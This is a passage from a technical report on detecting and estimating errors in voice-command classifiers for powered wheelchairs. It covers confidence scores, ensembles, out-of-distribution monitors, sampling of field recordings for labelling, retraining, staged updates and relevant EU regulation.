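Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) ran the broadest comparison in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*. They tested image classifiers on ordinary test images, corrupted images, unfamiliar subtypes of known classes, and entirely new classes. For each error detection method, they calculated the error rate among the outputs it accepted, averaged over all thresholds. No published method beat the simple probability score across this range of images, although sometimes the best version of that score averaged 50 runs with randomly chosen neurons switched off.

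Like DeepCover, ConfidNet, one of the losing methods, trains an extra model to evaluate the network's output. On photographs from wildlife cameras, its average error rate was 14.3%, against 6.2% for the simple score. On medical images ConfidNet did better, with 0.5% against 1.0%. A trained predictor can therefore help on one task and do harm on another, so good results on eight command words would be weak evidence that it works on a different vocabulary.

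The score can be less reliable on a cheap chip that stores numbers at low precision. When Jaeger and colleagues stored scores as 16-bit numbers, many high probabilities rounded to exactly 1, which erased the differences between them. Moving from 64-bit to 16-bit numbers lowered the AUC from 0.95 to 0.69 for one large image network, but only from 0.94 to 0.92 for an ordinary convolutional network. A device that calculates with 8-bit integers should therefore convert the final scores to a finer format before comparing them.

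One threshold may also not suit every word. Gundluru, Arigala and Kodukula (2026) study systems that accept any keyword a user chooses in *CORD-KWS*. They point out that a common training method teaches a model to rank the right keyword first but doesn't make its absolute scores comparable, which a fixed threshold requires. They add a training objective to correct this. For a fixed set of eight commands, a maker could instead set a separate threshold for each.

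There is still a reasonable argument for looking inside the network. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) notes that guidance from Europe's aviation safety agency distinguishes between monitoring a model's input, its output and its internal representation. An image can look normal and produce a confident output even though the network has failed to detect the features it usually relies on. Similarly, a speech classifier might recognise "stop" without detecting the hiss of the opening "s".

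### Ensembles and disagreement between layers

An ensemble is a group of networks trained for the same task from different random starting weights. The device can use disagreement among them as a simple measure of how uncertain a label is, for example when 18 of 20 networks label a recording "stop" and two label it "go". Averaging their outputs can also prevent errors. In Weiss and Tonella's tests on small photographs, the ensemble raised accuracy from 82% to 86% before any check rejected an output.

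The study recommends ensembles where computing power allows, but only one of its four ways of combining an ensemble ranked better on average than a single network's top probability. Across three image tasks, counting the networks that disagreed had an average rank of 3.9, where lower is better, against 5.1 for the single network. The other three ensemble methods averaged between 6.2 and 7.8, and no method ranked first on every task.

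About 20 networks were enough for most measures. A small device may have enough memory for that many. Twenty copies of the 38,600-weight network that MLCommons specifies would take about 0.8 megabytes at one byte per weight, and Garai and Samui give two megabytes as a typical limit. But the chip would have to do 20 times as much computation on every stretch of audio, unless it ran the other 19 networks only after the first had detected a command.

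Xiao and colleagues' SelfChecker checks whether a network's internal layers agree with its final answer. For each layer and each class, it uses the training data to estimate which patterns of neuron outputs are common. When a new input arrives, it finds the class whose usual pattern best matches the output of each layer. If most of a selected group of layers match a class other than the final answer, it raises an alarm and suggests an alternative. The method is based on an earlier finding that a network sometimes reaches the right answer in a middle layer and then changes it.

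On four image collections, SelfChecker raised alarms on 60.56% of wrong outputs and 2.04% of correct ones. If those rates held for speech, a classifier with a 5% error rate would make 50 errors in 1,000 commands, and SelfChecker would catch 30, miss 20 and raise 19 false alarms. Xiao and colleagues compared it with three other detectors, including ConfidNet, but not with a simple score threshold. They expect it to work on recurrent networks but didn't test it on any. DeepCover's speech networks have only one recurrent layer, so SelfChecker would have few layers to compare. The alternative SelfChecker suggests could be useful in a wheelchair, which should respond differently to a doubtful "go" that might be "stop" than to one that might be "no".

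### Why unfamiliar doesn't mean wrong

Other detectors, including DeepCover's count of new states, measure how far an input lies from the training data. They need no examples of errors, which makes them attractive to a maker who has few, but they don't directly predict whether the classifier will make an error.

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) shows the difference between unfamiliar inputs and misclassified ones, using photographs of animals and vehicles. A moderate increase in brightness lowered a network's accuracy from 93.7% to 80.4%. A detector that rejected all the brightened pictures would have discarded about four correct outputs for every error. The same network also misclassified 127 of the 50,000 images it had trained on, although no input could be more familiar.

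They then calculated what a perfect detector of unfamiliar images would achieve. When the unfamiliar images belonged to classes the network had never learned, every label on them was wrong. Even then, the detector typically missed more than 7% of all errors, because the network also got some familiar images wrong. The detector did worse when the unfamiliarity came from blur, brightness or deliberate attacks. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) and *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) also hold that researchers should judge a monitor by whether it rejects wrong outputs.

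Jaeger and colleagues found similar results in their comparison. Methods designed to detect unfamiliar input did best on images from a completely different setting, such as house numbers shown to a classifier of animals and vehicles. On corrupted images of the usual kind, which are more comparable to a hoarse "stop", one distance-based method had an average error rate of 1.6% among accepted outputs, compared with 1.0% for the network's own probability.

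Guérin and colleagues also suggest a fix that would suit DeepCover. They removed misclassified training images before building a monitor that draws boxes around normal network activity. The share of errors it caught rose from 75% to 77%, with almost no change in precision. DeepCover calculates its share rate from the network's own labels, including the wrong ones. Training accuracy is just above 95%, so up to 320 of the 6,400 clips could be misleading the predictor, and leaving them out would take no extra work.

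Unfamiliarity is more useful for catching words outside the vocabulary. Any label that DeepCover's network gives to "hello" is wrong, so rejecting the word can't be a false alarm. Adding an "unknown" label helps only if its training examples resemble what the device will hear. *PatchDSU* (2025) tested keyword spotters on other speech collections, where the unknown words were more varied than the 25 in Speech Commands. On TED-LIUM, a collection of recorded talks, the F1 score was far lower with unknown words than without them. The paper gives the gap as over 30% in one passage and over 20% in another, and attributes it to differences in recording quality and vocabulary. In Jaeger and colleagues' tests, unfamiliarity detectors lost most of their advantage when the new classes were similar to the old ones, so words that resemble a command, such as "top" for "stop", will probably be the hardest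 to catch.

A maker can't measure in advance how many unfamiliar inputs such a detector will catch, because nobody has a representative sample of everything unfamiliar. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases* (2022) makes this point about vehicles and adds that simpler checks can have a measurable effect. If half of a system's unsuitable uses occur outside Germany, and the vehicle recognises that it has left the country 99% of the time, the check catches at least 49.5% of all unsuitable uses. On a wheelchair, measuring background noise could serve as such a check.

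False alarm rates are easier to estimate, but they change with the conditions. Weiss and Tonella set their thresholds to give 10% false alarms on ordinary data. The score check then accepted 88% of ordinary handwritten digits but only 48% of corrupted ones. Accuracy on the corrupted digits rose from 74% overall to 96% among those accepted. These figures imply that the check caught about 93% of the errors and rejected about 38% of the correct outputs. A voice-controlled wheelchair could likewise raise far more false alarms in the street than in a quiet bedroom.

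### What the chair does with an alarm

Weiss and Tonella assume that the device has a safe fallback, such as parking a self-driving car at the roadside or passing an image to a person. A wheelchair has no single fallback that is safe everywhere, so its response should depend on what it is doing and which label is in doubt:

| Chair | Doubtful label | Sensible default |
|---|---|---|
| still | go | stay still and ask again |
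| still | stop | stay still without asking |
| moving | stop | stop at once |
| moving | left or right | slow down and ask which way |
| moving | go or up | slow down, because the user may have said "stop" |

Sensors or the user's settings may have to override these defaults, for example on a road crossing.

The extra computing causes little of the delay. DeepCover's features take little computation and the tree adds only a few comparisons, though the final state isn't available until the word has ended. SelfChecker added about 35 milliseconds in its developers' tests, during which a chair moving at one metre a second travels 3.5 centimetres. A small chip would probably be slower. Asking the user takes much longer. If the prompt and the answer each last a second and the chair needs another 0.8 seconds to respond, it travels 2.8 metres at full speed. Slowing to a quarter of that speed at the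 alarm would cut this to about 0.7 metres, plus the braking distance.

Refusing doubtful commands is dangerous when the command is "stop". Guérin and colleagues describe a missed error as a loss of safety and a false alarm as a loss of availability, meaning that the system fails to deliver a correct service when needed. For "stop", a loss of availability is also a loss of safety, because the chair keeps moving. If a user says "stop" 40 times a day and the check gives false alarms on 10% of correct labels, a chair that refused every doubtful command would ignore about four correctly recognised "stops" a day. At a 1% error rate, the classifier alone would mislabel one "stop" every two or three days, so the check would cause far more failures to stop than it could prevent.

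The maker should therefore set the threshold by comparing the harm from each kind of error. If driving on after a spoken "stop" is 100 times as bad as slowing down for nothing, the chair should slow down whenever the chance that the user said "stop" exceeds about 1%. DeepCover's predictor estimates only the risk that the label "go" is wrong, not the chance that the word was "stop" rather than "no" or a cough. The network's own scores include an estimate for each command, which is another reason to use them if the maker has calibrated them on the user's speech.

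Asking again works only if the second attempt is easier to recognise, but noise and slurred speech usually persist. With a false alarm rate of 38%, as on the corrupted digits, at least 14% of correctly recognised commands would trigger two alarms in a row, and probably more because the cause of the first alarm is still there. The people whose speech the classifier handles worst would spend the most time answering prompts, so the chair needs a limit on repeated questions and another way to take the answer, such as a large button or a head switch, if the user can operate one.

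## Sampling recordings from use and correcting the model

To measure how often the classifier is wrong, people have to listen to recordings from real use and compare what they hear with the classifier's labels. An error predictor can hold back a doubtful command, but its alarms don't show this error rate. Checking recordings is a form of field-based testing, which *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (2026), a review of robot testing, defines as running tests in the production environment or deriving them from it. *An Exploratory Study of Field Failures* (2017) argues that such tests must reach situations that developers can't foresee, without interfering with what the user is doing. Listening to saved recordings afterwards meets both requirements, since the users create the situations and the chair behaves as usual.

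### Estimating the error rate from a random sample

Suppose a wheelchair maker draws 1,000 commands at random from all those its classifier reported in a month. Listeners label them and find 30 errors, so the estimated error rate is 3%. The standard error of that estimate is

√(0.03 × 0.97 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0054

The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 1.9% to 4.1%. A user who gives 200 commands a day would therefore see between four and eight errors daily. Halving the interval's width would take 4,000 labelled commands.

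The interval is wider if several commands come from the same user. Suppose the 1,000 commands came from 50 users, 20 from each, and errors on two commands from the same user have a correlation of 0.1. The variance is then 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9 times as large, and the interval widens to between 1.2% and 4.8%. A few commands from each of many users therefore give a more precise estimate than many commands from a few users.

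Dangerous errors are rarer, so their rate is harder to estimate. If three of the 30 errors were a "stop" labelled "go", the estimated rate of that error would be 0.3%, with an interval from 0.06% to about 0.9%. By the rule of three, a sample with no such errors would still be consistent with a rate of up to 0.3%.

### Labelling more of the suspicious recordings

In a random sample, listeners spend nearly all their time on commands that the classifier got right. They find more errors if the maker first flags suspicious recordings, using an error predictor or simply a low top score. Suppose users gave 100,000 commands in the month and the predictor flagged 10,000 of them. The maker labels 500 from each group:

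| Group | All commands | Labelled | Errors found | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| flagged | 10,000 | 500 | 100 | 20% |
| not flagged | 90,000 | 500 | 5 | 1% |

The listeners find 105 errors, where a random sample of the same size would contain about 29. Dividing 105 by 1,000 gives an error rate of 10.5%, which is far too high because flagged recordings make up half the sample but only a tenth of the commands. Weighting removes this bias. The listeners heard one flagged recording in 20, so each error there stands for 20 errors. They heard one in 180 of the others, so each error there stands for 180:

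(100 × 20 + 5 × 180) / 100,000 = 2.9%

The 95% interval runs from 2.0% to 3.8%, slightly narrower than a random sample would give.

Shifting more of the labels to flagged recordings makes the estimate less precise. With 900 labels for flagged recordings and 100 for the rest, the listeners would find about 181 errors. But each error found among the rest would represent 900 errors, so one more or one fewer would move the estimate by 0.9 percentage points. The interval would widen to about 1.1% to 4.7%.

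The most precise split, called Neyman allocation, gives each group labels in proportion to its size multiplied by the standard deviation of its errors. Here that means labelling about 310 flagged recordings and 690 others. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, note that an operator usually can't calculate this split beforehand, because it depends on error rates that are unknown until recordings are labelled. They instead divide the labels according to group size and favour suspicious inputs within each group. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) approximates Neyman allocation for language models.

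The maker needs to include recordings that nothing has flagged as a problem when checking samples. *Label-Free Role-Aware Segmentation of Classroom Recordings* (2026) compared labels taken from a transcript with the output of software that separates teachers' speech from students', and checked samples even where the two agreed. The transcript labels were wrong 3.5% of the time where both indicated a teacher, and 56.5% of the time where both indicated a student.

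### Experiments with weighted sampling

*Operation is the hardest teacher* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2021) introduces DeepEST, an adaptive sampling method. It picks the first input at random. At each later step, it picks at random with a probability of 20% and otherwise favours inputs with warning signs, such as a top score below 70%. It weights each error it finds by the inverse of the input's chance of being chosen at that step.

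They tested DeepEST on five image classifiers. Each test drew 200 images from 10,000, and they repeated it 30 times:

| Network and images | Errors in all 10,000 | Average found at random | Average found by DeepEST using the top score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNet5, digits | 95 | 1.9 | 44.6 |
| LeNet5, digits | 132 | 2.8 | 65.1 |
| VGG16, photographs in 10 classes | 641 | 12.6 | 85.0 |
| ConvNet12, photographs in 10 classes | 1,934 | 37.9 | 106.1 |
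| VGG16, photographs in 100 classes | 2,952 | 57.3 | 131.2 |

This version found the most errors on all five networks, but it estimated accuracy less well than random sampling, with a mean squared error 1.2 to 7.2 times as large. Another version, which combined the top score with distance from the training data, found fewer errors, but its estimates were better than those from random sampling on three networks and worse on two. A maker therefore has to decide how much precision in the accuracy estimate to give up to find more errors to study.

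*DeepSample* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2024) later compared eight methods on nine image classifiers and two networks that predict steering angles. DeepEST and one other method gave the worst estimates. A simpler method offered a good compromise between finding errors and estimating accuracy. It draws each input with a probability proportional to one minus the network's top score, then divides each error by that probability. With 200 labelled handwritten digits, it found 70 errors on average, against 81 for DeepEST and 15 for random sampling. On the hardest images, though, random sampling estimated accuracy better.

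The simpler method is unreliable when errors have very high scores. Suppose one minus the top score averages 0.05 across all commands, and the network labels a "stop" as "go" with a score of 0.999. The method is 50 times less likely than average to draw that command, so the error counts as 50 if it is drawn. In a sample of 200, this one error would raise the estimated error rate by 25 percentage points. Drawing a fifth of the sample purely at random would limit any error's weight to five and its effect to 2.5 points.

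Marsigli and Lopez de Haro tested their combination of groups and weights on six datasets of images and tables. On a digit classifier with an error rate of 0.99%, 100 labels chosen this way gave an estimate as precise as about 900 randomly chosen ones. The advantage varied, and on a smaller digit dataset, weighting alone was more precise.

Little of this work has been on audio. Naranjo-Alcazar, Mesaros and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Bias Compensation for Robust Evaluation of Audio Classification Systems*, believe they are the first in audio to use weighting to correct for how recordings were chosen for labelling. Their classifier assigned 1,620 ten-second clips to 15 kinds of place, such as indoor spaces and vehicles. They chose clips for labelling in five ways, then estimated the weights by comparing the labelled clips with the whole collection. Weighting brought the accuracy estimate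 closer to the true accuracy when they had chosen clips for variety. No weighting method helped when they had labelled only the clips with the least certain outputs, probably because the sample then included no clips with confident outputs.

None of these experiments used speech commands. The arithmetic of weighting is the same for any kind of input, but how many extra errors a maker would find depends on how well the warning signs predict errors on its users' speech.

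### Choosing phrases to record

A maker can also invite people to record new test commands, and it has to choose what they should say. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Prioritizing Speech Test Cases*, built PROPHET, a tool for making this choice. They ran a speech recogniser on a small set of recordings, marked which words it got wrong, and trained the language model BERT to predict those mistakes from the text alone. PROPHET ranks each new sentence by the average predicted chance of error across its word pieces.

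In tests with three recognisers on 12 collections of accented English, PROPHET's selections had the highest word error rate in 35 of the 36 combinations. Every method was given the same total duration of audio. On average, PROPHET's selections exposed 12.63% more wrongly recognised words than those of the next best method. This figure is relative, so if the next best method's recordings had a word error rate of 20%, PROPHET's would have a rate of about 22.5%.

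PROPHET needs no audio to rank sentences, so a company can use it before paying anyone to speak. It can't rank unlabelled recordings from users, because it needs the correct text, which listeners have yet to supply. Even with that text, it would be of little use for eight commands, because every "stop" has the same text and would get the same score, whether the speaker was clear, hoarse or next to a lorry. It suits systems that accept whole sentences, such as the car assistant that turned off its driver's headlights.

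### Retraining on the errors

The maker should remove errors caused by a drowned-out word or a fault in the surrounding code before retraining the classifier, since these need other repairs. It should also keep some of the remaining errors for testing, preferably all those from certain users.

Hatala (2019), in *Practical Speech Recognition with HTK*, describes retraining without that separation. When an Indonesian recogniser for household switches misheard a sentence in use, Hatala added the recording to the training data, retrained the recogniser and tested the sentence again. Hatala reports that this corrected the errors but gives no figures, and retesting only the misheard sentence can't show whether other commands improved.

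*SpeechNet* (2022) provides better evidence from Comcast's voice-controlled televisions. Tang, Kumar and colleagues trained three speech models on customers' recordings of the 20 most frequent commands, and tested them on recordings from other customers and other days. The best model had a word error rate of 1.77%, compared with 7.60% for the outside service Comcast had used before. The outside service was a different model, so retraining doesn't explain the whole difference.

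Comcast made a cleaner comparison by training the same model on different labels. It took labels from the outside service's transcripts, many of which were wrong, and then removed doubtful ones, partly by checking what customers did next. For example, a transcript was probably wrong if the customer spoke again within 13 seconds. The best model's word error rate was 3.17% with the unfiltered labels, 1.77% with the filtered ones and 1.75% with human labels. But filtering raised another model's error rate from 3.68% to 4.08%.

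Retraining can also help with accents. Yang and colleagues retrained their recognisers on batches of selected recordings, which usually cut word errors by 10% to 30%. For one recogniser, the method of selection made little difference, as PROPHET's choices cut errors by an average of 19.3% and random choices by 18.8%. They tested each retrained recogniser on further recordings from the same collection, so the results don't show whether it became worse for anyone else.

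Before releasing an update, a maker should run the old and new networks on the same recordings and examine every command they label differently. Suppose the old network made 30 errors on 1,000 clips and the new one makes 20. The new network may have corrected 18 old errors and introduced eight others. If the two networks were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 8% of the time. If three of the new errors label "stop" as "go", a mistake the old network didn't make on these clips, the maker should not release the update, even though accuracy has risen.

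Updating the network can also disrupt software that uses its output. In the 2025 SE Radio podcast interview *Jacob Visovatti and Conner Goodrum on Testing ML Models for Enterprise Products*, Visovatti, an engineering manager at the speech company Deepgram, explains that a better transcript can disrupt a customer's program that searches it for product names. In a wheelchair, a retrained network might label commands more accurately but give them lower scores, so more of them would fall below a fixed threshold and the chair would ignore them. The maker therefore has to set the thresholds again and rebuild any state machine or error predictor, because retraining changes the hidden states they depend on.

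It is safest to release an update to a small group of users first. *AB/BA analysis* (Petegrosso, Baderdinni and colleagues, 2022) describes how Amazon compares two wake-word models by assigning each to a random group of users, then running each on the recordings the other collected. In one release, a conventional test set suggested that the new model would detect 3% more of the wake words, but the comparison in use showed 16% more. The test set came from recordings that current or older models had accepted, so it probably contained few of the words that only the new model could detect.

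The same method can also reveal a drop in detections. With a strict threshold, another new model detected 5% fewer wake words than the old one and made 43% fewer false detections. With a looser threshold, it detected 7% more wake words and made 33% more false detections. Each comparison took about 5,000 labelled recordings per model. For a voice-controlled wheelchair, a 5% drop could be unacceptable if the missed commands included "stop", so the maker would need to compare the versions command by command.

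### Recordings the maker doesn't have

The price of labelling is rarely the main obstacle. Tang and colleagues give the price of commercial transcription as $90 per hour of audio. At that rate, labelling the 219,000 one-second commands needed to support a claim of at most one dangerous error a year would cost about $5,500. Thousands of separate clips would probably cost more than the same hours of continuous speech, and Comcast has to protect customers' privacy by using its own staff, who are more expensive. Labelling errors also add work. In the classroom study, about two thirds of the apparent errors on teachers' speech were not the model's errors.

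Consent is a harder problem. A wheelchair user can agree to the recording, but a visitor whose conversation sets off a false detection has not agreed to it. The users who agree may also differ from those who refuse. If half of the users allow recording and have an error rate of 2%, and the half who refuse have a rate of 6%, the true average is 4% but the error rate in the sample will be 2%. Weighting by age or diagnosis could correct part of this bias if the maker has that information and if people of the same age or with the same diagnosis have similar error rates whether or not they agree to recording.

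Missed commands may leave no recording. Petegrosso and colleagues explain that keyword spotters save audio only after a detection, to protect privacy, so nobody can directly measure how many keywords a model misses. Their method can still estimate how many wake words a new model detects relative to an old one. Suppose listeners confirm 1,000 real wake words collected by the old model, and the new model detects 950 of them. They also confirm 1,000 collected by the new model, and the old model detects 850. The new model then detects about 1.12 times as many wake words as the old one (0.95 / 0.85). This ratio doesn't show what share of all wake words either model detects, because words that both miss appear in neither collection. The old and new models might detect 80% and 89%, or 40% and 45%.

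To count those words, someone has to listen to audio that the device would normally discard. The classroom study sampled stretches that its software had discarded as silence and found that they contained about 7% of the speech. Sampling would be much less efficient with a wheelchair. If a user is awake for 16 hours and the chair misses ten commands, only one second in 5,760 contains a missed command, and the listeners would also hear a lot of the user's private life.

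Looking for repeated commands is a more targeted way to find such failures. The chair could keep the last ten seconds of sound in memory and, with the user's permission, save them only when it recognizes "stop". If the user had to say it twice, the recording would probably include the failed attempt. This method would find examples for retraining but wouldn't show how often the model misses commands, because it leaves out every missed command that the user never repeated successfully.

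Devices that never send audio out can still count alarms, repeated commands and unfamiliar states, and send only the totals. A larger model could label the recordings automatically, so that no person hears them, but its mistakes can distort the result. In a simulation by Petegrosso and colleagues, a labelling model with a slight bias towards accepting the new model's false detections reduced the measured improvement in detection from 12% to 8%. For a wheelchair without a connection, the maker could ask the user to say each command several times during a service visit. The correct labels would be known in advance, but the user would be speaking calmly in a parked chair.

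### Duties after release

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to collect and analyse data on how those systems perform throughout their lifetime. Once the high-risk duties apply, whether this one covers a command classifier will depend on the product that contains it. A safety component of a medical device is high-risk under the Act only if the device needs an assessment by an outside body. The EU generally puts powered wheelchairs in its lowest class of medical device, which manufacturers certify themselves, so a wheelchair's classifier would probably fall outside Article 72.

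The EU's medical device regulation applies to the wheelchair in any case. It requires manufacturers to monitor their devices after sale and report serious incidents, which would include a serious injury caused by a misclassified "stop" command. It doesn't require them to sample recordings or measure the classifier's error rate, but a manufacturer could include both in its monitoring plan.

ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, deals with hazards that arise even though no part has failed, and it includes monitoring during use. The Z20's response to the request about its reading lights fits the description of a hazard of this kind. But the standard mainly concerns driver assistance and automated driving, where the vehicle has to sense its surroundings, so whether it applies to voice control is open to interpretation. It doesn't cover wheelchairs, and carmakers follow it voluntarily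 unless a law or contract requires it.
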